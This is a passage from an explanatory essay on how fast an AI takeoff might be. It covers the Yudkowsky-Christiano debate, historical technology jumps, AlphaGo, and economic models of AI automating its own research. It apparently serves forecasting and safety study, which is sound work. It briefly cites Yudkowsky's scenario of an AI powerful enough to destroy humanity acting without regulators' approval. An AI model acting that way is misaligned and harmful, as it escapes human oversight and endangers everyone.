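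Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether economic output would give warning of a takeoff. Yudkowsky thought regulators would keep most useful AI out of the economy for years, as they do with new vaccines, but that an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would act without their approval. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died. On that view, steady growth today is no evidence against a hard takeoff. Christiano objected that it isn't evidence for one either, and that Yudkowsky shouldn't claim to have foreseen past progress in AI if his theory allowed almost anything to happen before the catastrophe.

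Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of the chat looking for something to bet on. A few months later they found a question on which they differed a little. Yudkowsky thought an AI was slightly more likely to win the International Mathematical Olympiad soon, under an agreed definition of winning, than Christiano did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. These results favour Yudkowsky only slightly, because the question was how soon AI would become good at competition mathematics, not whether it would improve suddenly.

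### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for sudden change is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and only the human lineage went on to build spaceships. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but those brains turned out to be general enough for metallurgy and nuclear physics, which had never been selected for. Because evolution adds only a modest number of genes in that time, he infers that some small changes to a mind's design bring many abilities at once. AI developers might come across such a change too.

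According to Astral Codex Ten, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each took about a fourfold increase in neurons, but only the second had dramatic results. The post also scales the second step to the history of AI. That step took seven million years, which is 1.4 per cent of the 500 million since the Cambrian period, and 1.4 per cent of the time since AI research began in the mid-1950s is about one year. The post calls this comparison of timescales forced, and there is no reason the two histories should be proportional.

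Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, which has little to do with designing technology or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could therefore have gone unused for a very long time. AI developers want useful systems, so they would look for such changes from the start and find them while the gains were still small. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales jump when it finally does, but few companies would make that mistake.

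The reply is less convincing for differences between people. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of about ordinary size but was far better than most people at the kind of thinking that produces technology. When a reader raised this, Christiano agreed that his argument was weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technological ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky granted that a deliberate search for generality might follow a different curve from human evolution. But he objected that Christiano had explained why the precedent might not apply and then gone back to assuming that progress is smooth by default. This objection seems right, because Christiano's reply makes human evolution weaker evidence for a hard takeoff but doesn't make it evidence for a soft one.

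*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later post on the same dispute, examines Christiano's reply in two parts, beginning with whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture. The post assigns probabilities to three explanations for why no other animal has anything like human language and teaching. Such skills may be of little use to a species with poorer general and social abilities (40 per cent), evolution may not have selected for them directly (45 per cent), or they may be too complex for such a species to acquire (15 per cent). Only the second explanation fits Christiano's reply well.

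In the first explanation, a small improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable quite abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with a probability of 90 per cent, the first mistake comes at the tenth learner on average. At 95 per cent, it comes at the twentieth. A sudden gain of this kind could occur even if evolution had not failed to exploit an earlier opportunity.

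The second part is whether AI researchers would avoid comparable oversights. They have not always done so. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of early neural networks, the field largely dismissed an approach that now dominates it. The details of a modern neural network also come from a training process rather than from its developers, who can reward only what they know how to measure. An ability that nobody can specify may go untrained for years, much as culture did among apes. The post gives a probability of only 30 per cent that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. Its author acknowledges that the numbers are guesses, and working through the argument moved the author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

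### Jumps in past technologies

Human evolution is only one case, so it helps to know how often sudden progress happens in general. The largest study of this question is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. The researchers listed inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own ideas, searches and suggestions from others. For each one, they looked for a measurable quantity it might have affected, such as the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and collected historical data on it.

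AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years' progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything bigger as large. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

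Of the 38 historical trends examined, 20 contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. But many of the trends before these jumps were too irregular to support firm conclusions, and only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
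| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A much faster cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a weapon of terror |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
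| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New theory of design, busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, huge spending, chain reaction |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Missiles need great speed to go that far |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | New class of material |

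AI Impacts sought out trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its figures are something like an upper bound for technology in general. Even in these trends, large robust jumps accounted for only about 14 per cent of all progress, and each trend averaged about one such jump per thousand years. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), an earlier study of software, similarly found that algorithms in six areas tended to improve incrementally and fairly smoothly from year to year.

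This is good evidence that century-sized jumps are rare, but it is less reassuring about AI than it seems. If a technology's performance doubles every year, five years' progress in one step would make it 32 times as good. A jump of that size could matter enormously in the middle of a takeoff, but it would fall below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate jump. Thresholds of ten and a hundred years suit ships and bridges better than AI, where leading systems may be obsolete in a few months.

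The causes of the jumps are more informative than their number. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) shows how steady progress in one quantity can cause a jump in another. Early aircraft were already about as fast as ocean liners but couldn't cross an ocean. Their speed and range both improved for years, and when their range reached the width of the Atlantic, the record for the fastest crossing jumped by all the speed they had gained. The missile's jump had a similar cause, and somebody who had plotted the speeds of rockets and aircraft could have predicted it. An AI that improved steadily but was useless below some level of reliability might produce the same effect. Nuclear weapons are a more worrying precedent, because by the time physicists understood that they were possible, it was already worth spending a fortune to build one.

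Jumps also differed in what followed them. After the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. By contrast, nearly four thousand years passed before anybody built something taller than the tallest pyramid. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

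How large a jump the *Great Eastern* made in ship size depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was a jump of about 400 years. But the largest warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola, and if all ships were on that curve, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. The same hyperbola implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, yet it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. This is a reason for caution when extending accelerating curves in AI.

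### Growth modes and small innovations

Gradualists also cite the growth of whole economies. Astral Codex Ten presents a graph of British output as a smooth exponential curve on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to find, but includes no economic history with it. Total output would look fairly smooth anyway, because it combines thousands of industries that adopt new machines at different times. The graph is therefore better evidence that inventions take time to spread than that they are developed gradually.

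Hanson argues that most of the inventions are small too, based partly on how often academic papers are cited. A few papers get many citations and most get very few, but the distribution is similar across fields, so he sees no sign that AI research advances by unusually big leaps. Citations are a rough guide, since they measure how often researchers mention a paper rather than how much it improved anything.

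His account of long-run growth allows for faster change. He divides the past into three growth modes, with the human economy doubling roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Each transition took less time than one doubling under the previous mode. If the next transition follows this pattern, the economy will take about a decade to reach the doubling time of weeks or months that he expects. That is too slow to be a hard takeoff as defined here, though growth afterward would be faster than any in history.

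Two transitions are little evidence for a pattern, and the estimates for foragers are extremely rough. The spread of farming, the most transformative economic change before industry, may also have been a fast takeoff by Christiano's standard, though it took thousands of years. Christiano expects a slower doubling of world output to come before a much faster one. AI Impacts searched for exceptions and pointed to a period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when farming was spreading.

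### Did AI jump at Go?

The closest precedent is the board game Go. Yudkowsky thinks DeepMind's program AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength with only a little new technology, but Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly overestimates the jump.

Computer Go progressed slowly over the long run. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968 and AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, to May 2017, nearly half a century later. Progress between those dates is hard to measure because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so have no reliable ratings.

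The years just before AlphaGo matter most. The leading earlier method, Monte Carlo tree search, evaluates a move by playing out many possible games. One commenter in the debate pointed out that it had stopped improving, and that programs relying on it alone still could not approach human champions in 2021. But programmers had already begun to make progress with deep learning before AlphaGo. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, counting their programs narrows the gap between AlphaGo and its predecessors somewhat but doesn't close it.

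Hardware explains part of the rest of the jump. DeepMind tested many versions of AlphaGo, some on a single machine and others across several, and their ratings varied widely. Comparing the strongest version with an older program therefore also compares a large research team using a cluster of computers with a small team using very little hardware. Christiano's main explanation is that strength jumped by perhaps a few years' progress because a large laboratory suddenly entered a field of lone programmers. He says this can't happen again in a field where everybody is already spending heavily.

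This explains the jump, but the jump was still sudden. To judge whether AI in general could jump in the same way, it is useful to ask whether somebody could still multiply the resources behind an important but neglected idea. Yudkowsky thinks so, even in an industry worth trillions, because the decisive idea might come from a part of the field where few have invested.

AI could also overtake people abruptly while improving at a steady rate. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it passes nearly the whole human range and transforms society. Similarly, if human players occupy a narrow band of all possible Go strength, a steadily improving program could go from beatable to unbeatable within a few years. Christiano expects AI to move through the human range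 slowly on many tasks, so the time each crossing takes helps distinguish the two men's views even when no trend breaks.

Both descriptions probably apply to Go. Programs improved faster after DeepMind began working on the game, and the narrow range of human skill made the rise look even more sudden. A graph of the strength of DeepMind's programs over the four years or so of their development would probably have looked continuous to anyone inside the company, but people outside saw only the matches. Nobody seems to have settled how much of the jump remains after adjusting for hardware. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a follow-up project, quotes AI Impacts as calling this a particularly important test still to be done.

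Progress in chess was much less sudden. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. Christiano would add that programmers had worked on chess much harder and for much longer.

### What analogies leave open

Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, AlphaGo and the Wright brothers as precedents for sudden change, while Christiano cites computers, ships and chess engines as precedents for gradual change. Debaters call this exchange of convenient precedents "reference class tennis". More examples won't help much, because few cases closely resemble AI. General intelligence evolved to the human level only once, as far as anyone knows, and the economy has changed its growth mode perhaps twice.

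The choice of metric is just as much of a problem. OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank perplexity, which measures how well a program predicts text. Yet GPT-3 could do things that nobody had predicted from its score. Nobody could tell from the trend what score a model would need to be useful in practice. Recent jumps in AI test scores raise the same problem. Christiano responded by offering to forecast gradual change in whatever measure Yudkowsky preferred, including revenue and the number of jobs AI does. That is a fair challenge, but nobody could work out from a revenue forecast when an AI could design a superweapon.

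The most important difference between AI and every precedent is that no earlier technology did its own research. Steam engines helped build better steam engines by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people had to come up with all the ideas. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Moore's law, under which the density of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. Researchers whose minds ran a million times as fast as ours could do as much thinking in 20.9 hours as took place between Socrates and Alan Turing. Their next chip would presumably take less than a year and a half, though they would still have to wait for factories.

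Christiano doesn't think AI research done by AI has to break the trend, because he expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky disagrees. He argues that a small change in feedback can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, as in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, about one in 22,000 is left after ten thousand generations. If each produces 1.001, only 0.2% more, there are about 22,000 for every one at the start.

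The analogy to neutrons is imperfect because discoveries don't decay. An AI that makes one useful improvement a year keeps all of them, so it may eventually reach the same point even if it rarely succeeds. AI can also do some of the research before it can do all of it. Astral Codex Ten points out that in many laboratories interns do a large share of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems, so a researcher can clearly be capable of most of a project but not all of it.

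Even a continuous takeoff might not leave much time. Christiano imagined a point at which AI had doubled the speed of the entire field, with the next doubling taking perhaps six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year. His takeoff would be continuous, with useful warning beforehand, but the last part could be nearly as fast as the scenarios he was arguing against. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last a month, or possibly an hour.

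## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how much one improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Economists and philosophers have since put the question into equations. We can't use these equations to predict how fast a takeoff would be, because nobody knows all the numbers that go into them, but they do show which numbers matter.

### One equation and three kinds of growth

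Let A be the capability of the best AI systems, on some scale that we can leave open for the moment. In the simplest model, the rate at which A rises depends only on A:

dA/dt = kAʳ.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) begins with this equation, a common starting point for models of AI that improves AI. The constant k sets the initial pace, and r determines how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement. To see what r does, suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.69 a year.

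| Years | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 53 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 865 |
| 2.9 | 4.0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

When r is 1, A doubles every year. When r is 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.345t)², and the denominator reaches zero after about 2.9 years. By then A has passed every finite level, so its graph has a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians also call a singularity. When r is 0.5, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last, with the first taking about 14 months, the second 20 and the third 29.

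Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects AI to become infinitely capable. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until they run short of food. Similarly, a curve that heads for infinity might describe AI well for a while, before some limit takes over. It may also be hard to tell which curve applies. After one year the values in the three columns are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, and measures of AI capability are rough enough to obscure differences of that size.

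### Where r comes from

Many recent authors get r from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, L researchers improve a technology A at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where δ stands for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way. The other exponent, β, is greater than zero and allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an example from AI: developers gained a good deal by removing duplicated text from their training data, but they could make that gain only once.

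If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of A falls. AI changes this because a program can do the research. Suppose that AI researchers run on a fixed stock of computers, C, and that A measures how efficiently they run. The number of AI researchers is then C × A, so every improvement in A also adds researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives the first equation again, with

r = 1 + λ − β.

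Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and with k still at 0.69, A reaches infinity after about seven years. With β at 0.9, r is 0.8 and growth slows. In this model, an intelligence explosion follows only if the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find, whereas Good thought it would "unquestionably" follow.

Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in efficiency, with a growing number of equally intelligent AI researchers. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since these researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the derivation assumes that AI already does all the research, which is a large part of what sceptics doubt.

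### Loops with several links

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and let people and AI do research together. They look for conditions in which AI progress speeds up even though outside inputs, such as human labour or compute, do not grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their analysis is based on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent.

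The baseline model has two loops. In one, better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, called the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, where only the first loop operates, economists have found its strength to be well below 1.

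Suppose, for illustration, that the first loop has a strength of 0.4. In the core loop, 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.9 per cent. The strength of the core loop is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the total is 1.12, so progress accelerates. Now suppose that AI helps much less with research because people still have to choose the experiments, and the 0.9 falls to 0.2. The strength of the core loop drops to 0.16 and the total to 0.56. Doubling the other elasticity from 0.8 to 1.6 would raise the total to only 0.72. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop, and a value of zero reduces the loop's strength to zero.

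This resembles a quantitative version of Barrett and Baum's fault tree. The links along a loop are like conditions under an AND gate, and separate loops are like alternatives under an OR gate. But loops add up, so several that are too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together.

Links can also weaken as progress continues. Researchers might run short of compute for experiments, good data, or people with the judgement that AI lacks. Several teams have tried to measure the possibility of a compute shortage. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some algorithms than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred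 times as efficient raises the overall gain to 1.98, and no further improvement to that process can take it past 2. Observers might easily mistake the early part of such a spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion.

#### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop only needs AI to be good at improving algorithms, not at other work such as running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which affect the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would probably show up in work that a computer can check, such as software and much of mathematics, while messier fields lagged behind.

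A purely narrow acceleration would not amount to a takeoff, because it would fail Hanson's condition that the method work across many tasks. But narrow progress could lead to broad progress if, for example, an AI trying only to raise a benchmark score discovered a way of learning from very few examples that its developers could then use almost anywhere.

#### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the model by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen about 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. They also estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so a given percentage increase in effort has produced about the same percentage increase in efficiency. For AI to sustain its own acceleration, a tenfold gain in efficiency must therefore raise research effort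 at least tenfold. Because that gain is worth about 15 points on the index, AI must increase research productivity by about 15 per cent per point, continuously compounded.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Around that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Shortly before Opus 4.8 came out, Anthropic's own engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

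The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and engineering is only part of research. A lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

The threshold is no more certain than the estimate, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Other estimates listed in the paper go as high as tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, and the same 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than it did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster, developers are getting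 less efficiency for each unit of effort than the calibration assumes, and the threshold should be higher.

The calibration is modest evidence that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026. It is not evidence that progress was slow, because outside inputs were still growing quickly, and self-sustaining acceleration means acceleration that would occur even if those inputs stayed fixed.

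### How long each round takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but in practice developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. It can't be inferred from the loop's strength, and Ord shows that it matters a great deal for the most extreme kinds of growth.

Suppose that every round doubles capability and takes three months. Capability is 4 times its starting level after six months, 16 times after a year and 256 times after two years. Growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. Now suppose that the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. In months, the total is

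3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6.

If the first doubling of AI capability takes three months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into six months. The tenth, which takes capability past a thousand times its starting level, would finish about four hours before the six months end.

Ord takes a similar example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who suggested why the intervals might halve. If AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster, then each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, who finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes after four years.

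Bigger improvements don't have the same effect as shorter rounds. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, capability is 32,768 times its starting level, and during the latest round it doubled about every eleven days. If the pattern continues, after two years it will have grown by a factor with 77 digits. But capability will still be finite on any given date, because only a finite number of rounds will have taken place.

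Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total while capability grows without limit. Generation times that shrink to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original length don't meet this condition, because their sum is infinite. The size of the improvements hardly matters, since adding one unit of capability per generation would be enough if the generation times shrank quickly enough.

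Ord also finds growth of this intermediate kind in continuous models, though only in a narrow range. For example, if the rate of improvement is kA log A, with k at 0.69 and A starting at 10, then A squares every year, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This eventually overtakes every exponential curve but has no vertical asymptote. But when Ord accounts for the length of each round, this is the kind of growth he would expect from an explosive loop.

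Generation times almost certainly can't shrink to zero. Ord notes that an AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving the model's training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. The faster kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they probably run out of gains unless the slower kinds also progress. Ord describes a possible path in which AI gradually shortens generation times, growth speeds up until they can't get any shorter, and capability then rises at a fast but steady exponential rate until it levels off near some ceiling.

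This is a strong argument against infinite growth but a much weaker one against a hard takeoff, which doesn't require a vertical asymptote. Suppose each round doubles capability, and the rounds halve in length from 13 weeks until they reach a minimum of one week. After about six months, capability has doubled four times. It then doubles every week and grows about 67-million-fold in the following six months. Whether AI improves this quickly depends on the minimum length of a round, how much each round adds and how far away the ceiling is. Ord himself warns that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade's progress would arrive every year.

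He also warns in his paper against inferring an explosion from a graph. METR's time horizon could go to infinity if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses. That AI might still be poor at learning new things or having original ideas, and another AI might be far better. Similarly, an index that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would be growing faster than exponentially, but that pattern alone does not lead to a singularity.

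### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can improve AI by routes other than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought (2025), divides the process into three loops according to what the AI works on.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Rough chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
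|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip design | Research at chip companies | Fitting new designs into factories and making the chips, many months | 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Building and running factories | Building new factories, years | 80% | About 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

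Forethought bases the odds on how much improvement each doubling of research has produced. For software, the central estimate is 1.2 doublings of efficiency for every doubling of research by people or AI, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, each doubling of all research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. For robots that can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the inputs would roughly double output, and with any improvement in their design it would more than double output. The odds assume no regulation or conflict, so the overall chances are lower.

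The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. Forethought estimates about a 90 per cent chance of sustained acceleration if all three loops work together, but a loop that includes building factories can't start quickly. The software loop could take off within months, but it has a roughly even chance of accelerating or fading. Someone could therefore be confident of an eventual intelligence explosion and still doubt that there will be a hard takeoff.

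The room for growth also matters. Growth by a factor of 10¹² is about 40 doublings. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently doubled about every three months, and at that pace 40 doublings would take ten years, compared with 40 days at one doubling a day, which it regards as the theoretical maximum. In one of its scenarios, a software explosion slows down after a thousandfold gain, and slower growth from chips follows later.

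#### Davidson's models

Davidson had already combined software, hardware and spending in a model for his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the move from AI that can perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. Developers would get there in just under six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and in two years if it grew a hundredfold a year.

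He expected growth of at least fivefold, because companies would spend more on chips and research once AI was obviously valuable, and AI would do more of the research. In his simulations, automation shortened the crossing by a factor of about 2.5. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrived by 2100, he gave a 25 per cent chance that the crossing would take less than a year and a 50 per cent chance that it would take less than three. Even without any discontinuity in progress, he put the chance of it taking less than a year at about 15 per cent. His most important guess was the size of the gap. If some kinds of work are much harder for AI than others, it might automate a fifth of all tasks decades before it could do the rest.

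*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general successor to that model. In its economy, research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

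When there are several sectors, adding up the loops is not straightforward, because gains can pass back and forth between sectors. Cunningham and colleagues explain how to use a matrix of how much a 1 per cent increase in each stock, such as software or chips, speeds up the growth of every other. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures the strength of the whole network, and acceleration sustains itself if this eigenvalue is more than 1.

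Suppose there are only two sectors, software and chips. In each, 1 per cent more progress raises the pace of further progress by 0.6 per cent in the same sector and by 0.5 per cent in the other. Neither sector could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1, but the two together can, because the eigenvalue is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. An estimate based on software alone may therefore miss an explosion that also depends on chips.

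In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI had taken over all software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere, and a singularity followed within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not prevent it if automation advanced quickly enough. But the full automation of software research, which the simulation assumes, may be the hardest part in practice. Six years would also be long for a hard takeoff, although most of the gains from this kind of growth come near the end, as the last column of the first table shows.

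Economists are more confident that automating production would accelerate growth than that automating research would. In their review of the field, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines could make more machines, would by itself greatly raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. Forethought likewise gives the physical loop the best odds, though it expects that loop to be the slowest.

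### Efficiency against capability

Many models of research measure all research labour on a single scale, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli argues that this is implausible for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks that depend on one another. He uses "capability" for the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" for how much research a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can already do. Efficiency therefore includes doing a task better as well as doing it with less compute.

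Neither capability nor efficiency can make up for a lack of the other. Under his main assumption about how well extra work on one task can compensate for too little on another, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes research only about 6 times as productive as people alone could make it. If AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times, so raising the limit requires more capability. But more capability without more efficiency spreads the same computers over more tasks. If those computers can do as much work as the human researchers, total research can at most double, even if AI can do every task.

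An intelligence explosion driven by software therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to at least double both efficiency and the limit that the remaining human tasks impose. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for the limit, which meet both requirements, but only narrowly for efficiency.

The efficiency figure is the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, divided by the growth rate of research staff, which is slightly lower. The capability figure starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder and that the 96 test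 tasks resemble the work of an AI laboratory, and either assumption could be badly wrong.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published estimates. Efficiency passed its test in 56 per cent of them and capability in 85 per cent. Both passed in 49 per cent, slightly more than the 48 per cent expected if the two results were independent, because slow growth in research staff makes both tests easier to pass. He says the 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on how he chose the ranges. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency, which had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws, is the more likely obstacle.

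It is also the quantity researchers disagree about most. His four sources imply annual efficiency gains from about 1.1-fold to more than threefold. Learning the true figure would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both tests are passed, more than learning all the other inputs together.

This result is compatible with the lower estimate from Cunningham and colleagues because they estimated how much AI was already helping research, while Tadepalli asked whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over more of the research. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) offers a similar framework for research in general, in which AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

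### What each model assumes about a hard takeoff

Each model represents some of the conditions for a hard takeoff, such as Hanson's speed, breadth and range, as quantities and assumes that others are met.

| Model | Conditions it makes explicit | Conditions it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's model with AI researchers | More researchers must outweigh harder ideas | AI does all the research; rounds take no time; there is no ceiling |
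| Cunningham and colleagues | Every link must be strong enough; narrow gains must spread | For the calibration, past returns to research still apply |
| Ord | Rounds must become short; any ceiling must be far away | Each round delivers an improvement |
| Davidson (2023) | The gap must be small compared with the growth of effective compute | More effective compute keeps producing more capable AI |
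| Davidson and colleagues | Loops across sectors must outweigh harder ideas | In the simulation, AI does all software research |
| Tadepalli | AI must gain both efficiency and breadth | Compute for experiments is never short |

Tadepalli's model also leaves out two things that could make a takeoff faster. In the model, AI never takes over every research task, and an AI that judges what to study better than any human counts only as a more efficient worker.

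Discontinuity is the condition that fits these equations worst, because most of the models produce smooth curves. Whether such a curve counts as a break depends on the trend we compare it with, as with the *Great Eastern*. A sudden discovery would appear as a jump in k or r, both of which modellers set by hand.

Ord's rounds come closest to allowing a jump, because capability rises in steps. If AI capability had been doubling every year and one three-month round then multiplied it by 256, that round would contain eight years' progress at the earlier rate. The developer could prolong the round by waiting for more tests, but none of the equations gives the probability that it would.

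## Tests of AI systems as AI researchers

Most of these models assume that AI can do all of AI research, or will keep taking over more of it. Many also hold compute fixed to examine whether better software alone could make progress accelerate. Researchers have begun to test both ideas by giving AI systems research to do and by estimating how much AI research depends on compute.

### Research with a score

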